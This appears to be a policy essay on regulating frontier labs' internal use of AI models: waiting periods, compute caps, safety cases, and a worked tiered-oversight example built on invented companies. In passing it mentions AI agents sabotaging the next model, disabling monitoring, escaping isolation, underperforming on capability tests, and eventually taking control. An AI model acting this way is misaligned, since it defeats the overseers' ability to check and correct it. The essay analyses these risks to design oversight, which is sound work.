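Amodei's second and third principles would add outside checks to a company's assessment of its own model. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models, and embedded evaluators would check the company's controls. The government could also block internal training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

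The fourth principle is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei describes the use of AI to improve AI as a spectrum. At one end, companies use models to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period slows the whole cycle, so a regulator doesn't have to decide where on the spectrum the danger starts.

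The wait would cover only work on future models. Staff could use the new model from the first day to plan business strategy or fix bugs in a product. The wait would also end on schedule whatever the model was like, unless the agency extended it. It therefore provides oversight only if someone uses the time to examine the model.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter version. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The fingerprint would stop a company from backdating the start or swapping in a different model. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident. This brings in an outsider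 on the first day, though mainly as a timekeeper, since the developer would do the testing.

### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time.

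Mythos Preview shows how much the length of a waiting period matters. If Anthropic had finished training it on 24 February 2026, the day internal use began, a 14-day wait would have kept the model out of AI R&D until 10 March. A 60-day wait would have lasted until 25 April, more than two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and a 90-day wait until 25 May.

Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as capabilities research. Its embedded evaluators might notice a breach, but the commitment is voluntary and no regulator enforces it.

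The company has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

### How much time a waiting period buys

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how far each waiting period would push back two milestones. The figures are medians.

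| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI R&D | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. If a company could treat small upgrades as too minor to restart the waiting period, the delay would be shorter. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide distributions.

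*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model with superintelligence as the milestone. In this run, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The result is a useful check on the calculation, but it can't confirm the model's assumptions.

The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use. Suppose the newest model makes research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous one makes it 3.4 times as fast. During the wait, research would run 15 percent slower than with the newest model. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's six-week training delay, for which Lifland's modelling gives a median resulting delay of only two or three days, probably a slight underestimate.

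The forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about what AI will be good at. *AI Takeoff: Complex Tasks and Pacing* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the AI Futures model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether good test results reflect real value. When this skill improved at one sixth of the original model's rate, AI reached the white-collar milestone in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait. These models are probably more useful for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

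Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. That assumption makes the figure more generous to Anthropic than Gould and Bostock's estimate. By the same arithmetic, 60-day waits would delay it by almost a year.

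Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should avoid doing so, or at least delay it, regardless of what its competitors do.

His criticism is convincing if the 14 days are meant to slow AI development, but the rule is easier to defend as a trial. Anthropic will have to separate capabilities research from its other work, which any longer wait would also require, and Lifland sees value in practicing this. Two weeks could also be enough for some outside testing, since the investigators at OpenAI spent only six days on its premises.

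### Releasing a model before using it for research

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, wants to add a condition to Amodei's waiting period. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until that model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. Companies could take as long as they needed to prepare safeguards before release. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own research.

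Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen without such a rule. Releasing a model takes legal work, product design, safeguards and training in skills such as making slides, none of which helps a company automate its research. If a company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first, it has less reason to release its models. And as progress speeds up, a three-month lead over the public model will mean a larger gap in capability.

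Anthropic's policy allows the internal use that Patel wants to prevent. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. But under its 14-day rule, Anthropic can still use an unreleased model for AI R&D after two weeks. If Patel's condition were law, the company could not use new models for that research while their release was paused.

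Patel argues that if a company's safeguards are too weak for a public release, they are far too weak for AI R&D. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, a company shouldn't trust them to catch agents corrupting the training data for the next model. He says the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

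That argument is strong for unreliable monitoring or a model that disobeys its developer, but weaker for misuse, because the risk of misuse depends on who has access. Suppose one person in ten million wants to build a weapon and could get past the safeguards. A model with a billion users would reach about 100 such people, while a company with 3,000 employees would most likely have none. A perfectly obedient model could therefore be too dangerous to release and still be reasonably safe for staff to use.

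A model could also behave well in public use but badly in AI R&D. Ordinary users can't give it access to a frontier developer's training runs or model weights, so they wouldn't learn how it behaves with that access. If the public version refused to do AI research, users would see even less of the relevant behaviour. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for AI R&D once Fable, a public Claude model, had been out long enough, so the public might test a different version from the one doing the research.

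Public use would still reveal some relevant problems, such as a tendency to cheat on tasks or ignore instructions. It would also address Kwon and Casper's complaint that outsiders learn almost nothing about internal models. But nobody would have a duty to investigate, so the release condition doesn't replace an auditor. The condition also gives companies a reason to release models before their safeguards are ready, because every week spent on safeguards would delay the model's use in research.

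A long enough delay could achieve some of the same benefits without this incentive. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI R&D. The public would then probably have access to most models before companies used them for this work, but no company would have to release a model it considered dangerous.

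### Caps on research compute

A limit on a company's research could also depend on how much computing power the company uses, whichever model does the work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities R&D, meaning work that makes AI more capable. In the paper's illustrative example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities R&D and 19 percent for serving customers. A cap would shift much of that 64 percent to serving customers and safety research.

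They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration in progress as AI automates AI research) by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, and think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the time to prepare more lasting policies.

A cap on research compute works sooner than a waiting period because it reduces current research as well as research with future models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, using the cap to slow research immediately and the waiting period for its longer-term benefits.

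A percentage cap has the same weakness as the 5 percent limit on pharmacies, because the amount it allows grows with the company's total. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company with 100 units of computing power would have to cut capabilities R&D from 64 units to 15. If its total grew by 180 percent a year, the rate in ronbodkin's model, the cap would allow 42 units after a year and 64 after about 17 months. The company would then be doing less research than it could have without a cap, but no less than it does today. A limit set as a fixed amount avoids this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests 10 percent of spending on computation at the end of 2026 as one possibility.

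The AI Futures Project's August proposal used minimums instead. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. It would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then pay for discoveries that its competitors could use for free.

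Whether the extra safety research displaces capabilities research may matter less than these proposals assume. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the computing power for safety research can come from customers instead. In the model, if full-speed development had a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, taking computing power from customers early on would lower that chance to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. However, the model's regulator cannot delay any capability past a deadline, which could limit the benefit of slowing down. The results also depend on how well safety research works, which nobody knows.

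### The case against pacing by safety case

Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". One way to apply it would be to require a safety case that convinces outside auditors. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would have to stop until it had dealt with their concerns.

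Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, opposes relying on this now. A safety case for one deployment doesn't cover other dangers from a company's research, such as a foreign government stealing its methods. Waiting for a dangerous model could also leave too little time to stop.

Westover's second objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Companies could end up doing the same dangerous work with official approval, much as NECC's owner did after the outside review of his pharmacy.

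The AI Futures Project was more favourable in August, when it said its best guess at the ideal system was one that set a maximum level of risk. Auditors might, for example, hold each company to at most a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. But the group warned that such a system needed more preparation than a compute limit and would be easier for a government to abuse. Both articles treat risk assessment as important, and Westover mainly objects to waiting for it to mature before slowing down.

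The August article also gives a good reason not to drop safety cases altogether. They reward a company for choosing safer methods, while a compute cap treats safe and dangerous capabilities research alike. If a company caught its agents sabotaging the next model, a cap would let the agents continue on the remaining 15 percent, whereas an auditor who could reject the safety case could stop them.

### Thresholds on particular research activities

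IFP would slow only the riskiest automated research. The government would identify which automated activities could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that activity to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or helping society withstand new capabilities.

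This approach could appeal to people with different views on how fast AI will improve. Someone who doubts that automated research will speed up progress much can support a high threshold because they expect no company to reach it. IFP also wants policies to impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small, and to avoid penalising more cautious companies. It says AI could still improve much faster than today under such a policy.

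IFP has not yet set the thresholds, which is the hardest part. A rule might apply, for instance, when agents choose and run most training experiments without human review. Officials would then need an agreed way to count experiments and to tell a real review from a quick approval. IFP's nearer-term recommendations would help with this, including more disclosure by companies and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

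### Whether delay helps rivals

Any rule that slows a company may help its competitors. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law can reduce this problem within the United States by applying to every frontier developer there. A voluntary wait binds only the company that adopts it, which helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself but proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone.

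China is a harder problem. In August the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at about four to eight months. If China kept its current pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up from less than half of that lead to all of it.

But China's pace depends partly on American progress, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use American methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped entirely. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the work, that computing power could give the United States more automated researchers and faster experiments. The advantage could shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled its computing power and American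 companies didn't.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's own answer, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a 14-day wait and probably for a 60-day one. It is less certain for the much longer delays that Häggström and Westover want. Westover's preferred plan also includes seeking an international agreement.

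This objection has little force against outside review that doesn't stop work, since an evaluator can examine a model while staff use it.

### What each rule would have to measure

None of these rules needs a count of staff or teams, but each needs some other measurement.

| Rule | Role of outsiders | What someone must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and testing at each internal deployment | Test the model and check the company's controls | When internal use starts and which models count as new |
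| Government power to block | Decide whether the use may continue | How risky the use is |
| Waiting period after training | None required, though an agency may extend it | When training ended, how much stronger the model is, and what each use is for |
| Fingerprint filed with an auditor | Record the start date and allow emergency use | Whether anyone used the model for anything except testing |
| Public release first | May find problems, but have no duty to look | The release date, how closely the public and internal versions match, and what each internal use is for |
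| Cap on research compute | Audit the company's figures | All of the company's computation, sorted by purpose |
| Thresholds on research activities | Set the thresholds | How far AI has automated each activity |

Several of these rules depend on separating capabilities research from other work. Suppose a team uses a new model to find out why an older one cheats, and the fix also makes the older model better at coding. Anthropic's rule covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so the team could reasonably call this safety work. Larsen and Dean would count it as capabilities research because of its effect. Their definition is harder to evade, but it would restrict a lot of useful safety research.

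Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the necessary records in more detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the proposal's website. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and whether its output fed into training. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An independent auditor would check the figures.

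They admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computation, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities R&D might be using 21 percent.

The same logs could help enforce a waiting period, because they would show whether a new model had started any research jobs before the period ended. If an auditor checked them, the company would be subject to outside oversight even under a rule meant only to slow it down.

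## Building a tiered trigger: a worked example

Unlike a waiting period, a rule that brings in outsiders as a company's use of a model grows needs a threshold for that use. The easiest way to judge a threshold is to try it on figures. The three companies below and their figures are invented, and different figures could make any of the rules look better or worse.

### One model over twelve weeks

Alder has 3,000 employees, 300 of them researchers, and annual revenue of $10 billion. Twenty testers try its new model on problems the company has already solved in week 1. The researchers begin using it for real work in week 3. In week 6 Alder gives 2,000 employees coding agents built on the model, and in week 10 the agents begin to launch training runs.

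| Week | Users | Agent-hours that week | Operational agent-hours over four weeks | Internal share | What the agents can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 500 | 0 | 0.1% | Work on old problems only |
| 2 | 20 | 500 | 0 | 0.1% | Same |
| 3 | 300 | 3,750 | 3,750 | 0.6% | Read research code and propose changes |
| 4 | 300 | 6,000 | 9,750 | 1.0% | Same |
| 5 | 300 | 9,000 | 18,750 | 1.5% | Same |
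| 6 | 2,000 | 25,000 | 43,750 | 4.0% | Write to the main codebase after human review |
| 7 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 | 4.8% | Same |
| 8 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 104,000 | 6.3% | Same |
| 9 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 145,000 | 7.7% | Same |
| 10 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 | 9.1% | Start training runs, with a person approving each |
| 11 | 2,000 | 70,000 | 220,000 | 10.4% | Same |
| 12 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 260,000 | 11.8% | Start training runs without approval |

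The four-week totals leave out the testing in weeks 1 and 2. The internal share is based on the assumptions that Alder's customers use as much computation each week as 600,000 agent-hours would, that every agent-hour uses the same amount of computation, and that staff use no other model.

These rates of use are plausible for a leading developer. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI employee ran Codex, the company's coding agent, for 2.5 agent-hours on 11 June 2026. Alder's researchers average the same in week 3. By week 12, Alder's users average 8 agent-hours per working day, about a third of the August average in OpenAI's research organisation.

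A law would have to say exactly how to count these hours. Johnston and colleagues drop any gap of more than 30 minutes between an agent's responses, so an agent that waits ten hours for a training run to finish adds almost nothing. That is reasonable, since the agent is idle. They also leave out agents that run in batch scripts, which suits a study of how people work with agents. A legal count should include those agents, because people may supervise them least.

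### Four rules on the same figures

The first rule to try is an undefined "extensive use" standard, like the one in the California and New York laws. At Alder, it could apply from week 3, when every researcher has the model; from week 6, when most of the company does; or from week 10, when the agents start launching training runs. Alder would choose the date, at least until a regulator challenged it.

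A 5 percent threshold for the internal share takes effect in week 8, one week after a threshold of 50,000 operational agent-hours over any 28 days.

The fourth rule applies only to models that have passed a named test of ability in AI R&D. For these models, either 50,000 agent-hours or sensitive access is enough to trigger the rule. Sensitive access means that an agent can start training runs, copy model weights, or change the systems that monitor it. Alder's model passes the test in week 2, so this rule also takes effect in week 7, when use reaches 50,000 agent-hours.

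For Alder, then, the fourth rule is no better than a simple count of hours. Two other companies separate them.

Birch has 60 employees. It spent $150 million on training last year and earned $20 million. Five people test its new model in weeks 1 and 2, using 125 agent-hours a week. Operational use rises from 500 agent-hours in week 3 to 3,000 in week 12. From week 4, the agents can start training runs, and a person approves each one. Birch's few customers use the equivalent of 2,000 agent-hours a week.

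Cedar uses its new model exactly as Alder does, but has ten times as much external use. Cedar also runs an older, weaker model that spends 20,000 agent-hours a week sorting customers' complaints and has no access to anything else. Cedar's and Birch's new models pass the capability test in week 2, and the complaint sorter fails it.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined "extensive use" | Week 3, 6 or 10 | Week 3, later or never | Week 3, 6 or 10 |
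| 5 percent internal share | Week 8 | Week 1 (false alarm) | Never (miss) |
| 50,000 agent-hours in 28 days | Week 7 | Never (miss) | Week 3 for the complaint sorter (false alarm), week 7 for the new model |
| Sensitive access or 50,000 agent-hours, after a capability test | Week 7 | Week 4 | Week 7 |

The internal share gives the worst results. Birch crosses the 5 percent threshold while five people are testing, because their 125 agent-hours are 5.9 percent of the company's small total. Cedar's share never rises above 1.6 percent, and Cedar could run about 316,000 agent-hours a week internally before it reached 5 percent.

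The hours rule misses Birch, whose agents can start training runs but worked only 10,200 hours in the last four weeks. Only the fourth rule gets every case right here, but it could easily fail elsewhere. Harmless bulk work by a capable model would still trigger it, and it would miss a dangerous model that underperformed on the capability test.

All four rules are also weak because each takes effect only once, which the table doesn't show. Unless Alder picks the latest reading of "extensive", every rule has already taken effect by week 10, so giving agents the power to start training runs creates no new duty. A rule with several tiers can add duties at that point.

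### The four tiers

The tiers apply to any model that passes the capability test. They also apply to any frontier model that the developer hasn't tested, so that developers gain nothing by skipping the test.

| Duty | What triggers it | Can the use continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification within two working days | First operational use | Yes |
| Reports every quarter, and within four working days of a major change | 10,000 agent-hours in any 28 days | Yes |
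| Independent review lasting three weeks | 100,000 agent-hours in any 28 days, or any sensitive access | Yes |
| Prior approval, with a decision in 14 days | A model that passes a harder test would be able to start large training runs, or change its own monitoring, without a person approving each action | Only with a person approving each action |

A developer that reaches a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers. Alder's notification would be due in week 3 and its first report in week 5. Its volume would trigger a review in week 8, and reviewers would look at the agents' new access in week 10. Alder would need approval before week 12. Cedar's dates would be the same, and its complaint sorter would trigger nothing. Birch would give notice in week 3, then undergo its review and submit its first report in week 4.

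**Notification.** First operational use is a good starting point because it requires no numerical threshold that people could dispute, and a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. The notice should include a usage plan like the one chemical manufacturers submit before test-marketing a new chemical. The two-day deadline is a judgement call.

**Reports.** The 10,000-hour level is roughly what 200 people would use over 20 working days at the pace of OpenAI's median employee in June. Johnston and colleagues also found that employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 agent-hours a day, and at that pace seven people would use about 10,000 hours in the same period. So this level means ordinary use by a department or very heavy use by a small team. The exact level is still a judgement call, but not a very important one, because Alder would reach 5,000 hours in week 4 and 20,000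 in week 6.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes what such reports could contain, adapting the quarterly and urgent filings that US securities law requires of public companies. Developers would report the share of computation that goes to autonomous work in each category of AI R&D, and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. They would also have to state whether supervisors have enough time and information to check the work properly. Estimates that are harder to audit, such as how many researchers the AI replaces, would only supplement these figures.

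**Independent review.** The 100,000-hour level has the weakest basis. If an hour of ordinary work were as risky as one run of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 100,000 hours would produce about four unauthorised intrusions. The true number is probably much lower, so the level mostly reflects how many reviews a small agency could carry out. If the level were 50,000, reviewers would come to Alder in week 7. If it were 200,000, Alder would not reach it until week 11, but the access trigger would already have brought reviewers in week 10.

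The second trigger is easier to justify because the systems a model can access are a better guide to risk than how much the model is used. Deciding which systems count as sensitive takes judgement, but a short list is easier to check and harder to dispute.

At OpenAI's August rate, a research organisation of 1,000 people would pass 100,000 agent-hours on the fifth working day. At the largest developers, reviews would soon be so frequent that reviewers would be there permanently. ARI proposes something similar, a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

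**Prior approval** is for cases where a flaw could pass into the next model before anyone checked for it. Volume of use is not a criterion, since one training run might be enough to pass the flaw on. The tier applies only when a capable model has unsupervised access, because a false alarm would delay work unnecessarily.

A "large" training run could mean one above 10^24 operations, which is 1 percent of the threshold in the state laws, or any run that changes a model that staff or customers will use. Agents could then keep running small experiments overnight without anyone's permission. The 10^24 figure is a judgement call, and so is the harder capability test, which doesn't yet exist in a form outsiders could repeat. Until such a test exists, a legislature could apply this tier to every covered model and accept more false alarms.

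### What makes the tiers enforceable

Registration has to be compulsory, unlike for outsourcing facilities, and it needs a rule for which companies must register. The main duties in California and New York apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, and Birch's is far below that. ARI would instead cover a developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in a year. Birch would meet the spending condition, and so could a start-up with no customers.

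Congress is considering a different kind of tier, based on the size of the developer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Size is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but not to when its agents gain access to training runs, which Birch's agents do six weeks before Alder's.

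Developers would have to keep logs of agent-hours, each job's purpose and every change in access, perhaps for two years. The agents must not be able to edit these logs, and this needs testing because OpenAI has disclosed that internal agents could disable monitoring. A developer could also send the regulator a daily fingerprint of its logs, like the one annawang proposes for model weights, so that the regulator could detect any later change.

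The logs are only useful if someone checks them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply with the bill. An annual audit is much better than none, but all twelve of Alder's weeks could fall between two visits. Unannounced spot audits would help. If 5 percent of the jobs Alder labelled "testing" were really operational, an auditor who drew 50 of those jobs at random would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one mislabelled job.

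Staff may notice what a random sample misses. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft bill from June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft would bar developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, and Mollenkamp, of CQ-Roll Call, reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. A federal rule that displaced California's law would need to protect whistleblowers at least as strongly as California does, and the protection should cover contractors, who may run some of the evaluations.

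Penalties should grow with time. New York's maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.01 percent of Alder's annual revenue, and Alder might gladly pay that to avoid a review. A penalty of 0.05 percent of revenue a day would cost it $140 million over 28 days. The same formula would cost Birch only $10,000 a day, so the law should base the penalty on annual revenue or annual training spending, whichever is larger. Birch would then pay $75,000 a day.

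What the law doesn't punish matters just as much. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but it would protect a developer that corrects its own errors in good faith. It would never penalise a truthful disclosure by itself. Otherwise, the companies that searched their records most carefully would be penalised the most.

The tiers also need a separate duty to report serious incidents, including those in testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

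### Deadlines for the reviewer

Three of the four duties let work continue, so a slow regulator can't hold up a company at those stages. But the regulator needs a way to stop dangerous work that a notice or review reveals. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could halt development or internal use immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

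Prior approval is where delay matters. If Alder applied at the start of week 10, it would have an answer by the start of week 12 and lose no time, but if it applied in week 12, it would wait until week 14.

A law also has to specify what happens when the reviewer misses the deadline. In this design, the agents can keep starting training runs during the wait as long as a person approves each one. The law therefore doesn't need automatic approval, which would reward a developer for overwhelming the agency, or automatic refusal, which would let an understaffed agency stop research by doing nothing. If Alder's agents start 50 large runs a day and each approval takes ten minutes, the approvals would take a little over eight hours of staff time a day, about one person's job.

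That only works if the person approving each run actually examines it. Someone who approves 50 runs in five minutes isn't supervising them, so reviewers should check how long approvals take.

### How many reviewers it would take

One real case gives a rough idea of how long a review takes. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Because that was one person examining part of one company's defences, the estimate below allows three people for three weeks.

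The example assumes ten covered developers. Five are large, and each puts four new models a year into internal use. Each of those models needs two reviews and one approval. The other five developers are small, and each has one model and one review a year.

| Task | Number a year | Person-days each | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Reports | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Independent reviews | 45 | 45 | 2,025 |
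| Prior approvals | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Spot audits | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | | | 3,290 |

If each reviewer works 200 days a year, the total comes to between 16 and 17 full-time staff. At $400,000 each, including overheads, 17 would cost $6.8 million a year, about 8 percent of what IFP wants for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The estimate leaves out managers, lawyers and secure offices. It would nearly double if the large developers introduced models twice as often.

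Finding qualified people would probably be harder than paying them. ARI thinks the government can maintain enough expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously as the number of models grows. ARI would have government staff do all the examinations at first, because there is no healthy market in private reviewers. Accredited private reviewers could later take on some of the work. Developers' fees would go through a regulator-run fund, with a cap on how much of a reviewer's revenue could come from any one developer.

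Reviewers also have to keep up with changes in how the developer uses its AI. If they arrived at Alder at the end of week 8 and stayed for three weeks, the four-week total would rise from 104,000 to 220,000 agent-hours during that time, and the agents would gain access to training runs. The reviewers should be able to extend their work to cover the new access without starting again, which would also avoid some of the second reviews in the estimate.

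### Whether the tiers burden harmless use

The tiers would require different amounts of paperwork for different uses of AI. This matters because most internal use is harmless, and a developer could reasonably object to heavy paperwork for it. Cedar's complaint sorter, with 20,000 agent-hours a week, would trigger no duty, and a capable model that helped a small team draft emails would require one notice.

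The harder case is a capable model that reformats documents in a sealed environment. A thousand agents doing this around the clock would trigger a full review on the fifth day. That would be a false alarm, and raising the threshold would only delay it. It would be better to have a short review, in which the reviewer spends a day or two trying to break the isolation and, if it holds, exempts the project until its access changes. Inspecting the paperwork wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI also believed its test agents were isolated, and they weren't.

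Delaney and colleagues suggest that a report's depth should match the increase in risk. A routine quarterly report could largely restate the earlier safety case and refer to recent tests instead of repeating them. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, but they don't estimate the cost.

Suppose a notice takes a developer's staff 1 person-day, a report 10, a review 30 and an application for approval 15. In twelve weeks, Alder would spend 96 person-days on one notice, two reports, two reviews and one application, or about 0.05 percent of its employees' working time. Birch would spend 41 person-days, or 1.1 percent.

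The objection is weak for Alder and stronger for Birch, whose burden relative to its size is about 20 times Alder's. The government could pay for small developers' reviews and give them a report template. Exempting them would be a mistake, because Birch's agents have the access that makes a review worthwhile.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that significant changes may be so frequent that developers rush their reports. The rule can limit this by defining a major change as only new sensitive access or use beyond the plan in the original notice. Alder would then owe reports in weeks 5 and 10, whatever else changed in between.

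### Revising the numbers

Any threshold set in agent-hours will go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), median use in its research department, measured by the text the models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace it would grow about a thousandfold in a year. Running time has grown more slowly, at least among the heaviest users, whose daily agent-hours rose by nearly 88 percent between 7 April and 11 June. Even so, by winter a normal department could exceed a threshold that only unusual use exceeded in spring.

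Reviewing the thresholds at least every six months seems sensible, and the regulator should be able to raise or lower them. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. But thresholds may also need to fall, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation and an hour of an agent's work may become more dangerous.

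Before raising a level, the regulator should publish what its reviews found among the uses it plans to exempt. This evidence will be thin at first. If 30 reviews of developers between 100,000 and 200,000 agent-hours found no serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as one in ten. The list of sensitive access deserves more protection than the numerical levels. ARI's plan would let regulators add risk areas but not remove them, and the same rule would suit this list.

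ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it following a review by the Government Accountability Office. An expiry date helps prevent rules from outliving their purpose, but nine years is a very long time to wait to correct rules about AI.

The statute should set the first thresholds and apply them from the day it takes effect, even if everyone expects them to change. Otherwise the regulator could postpone enforcement while it works on better ones, as the FDA did with the 5 percent limit. The statute can prevent this by keeping the original thresholds of 10,000 and 100,000 agent-hours in force until the regulator has finished replacing them.
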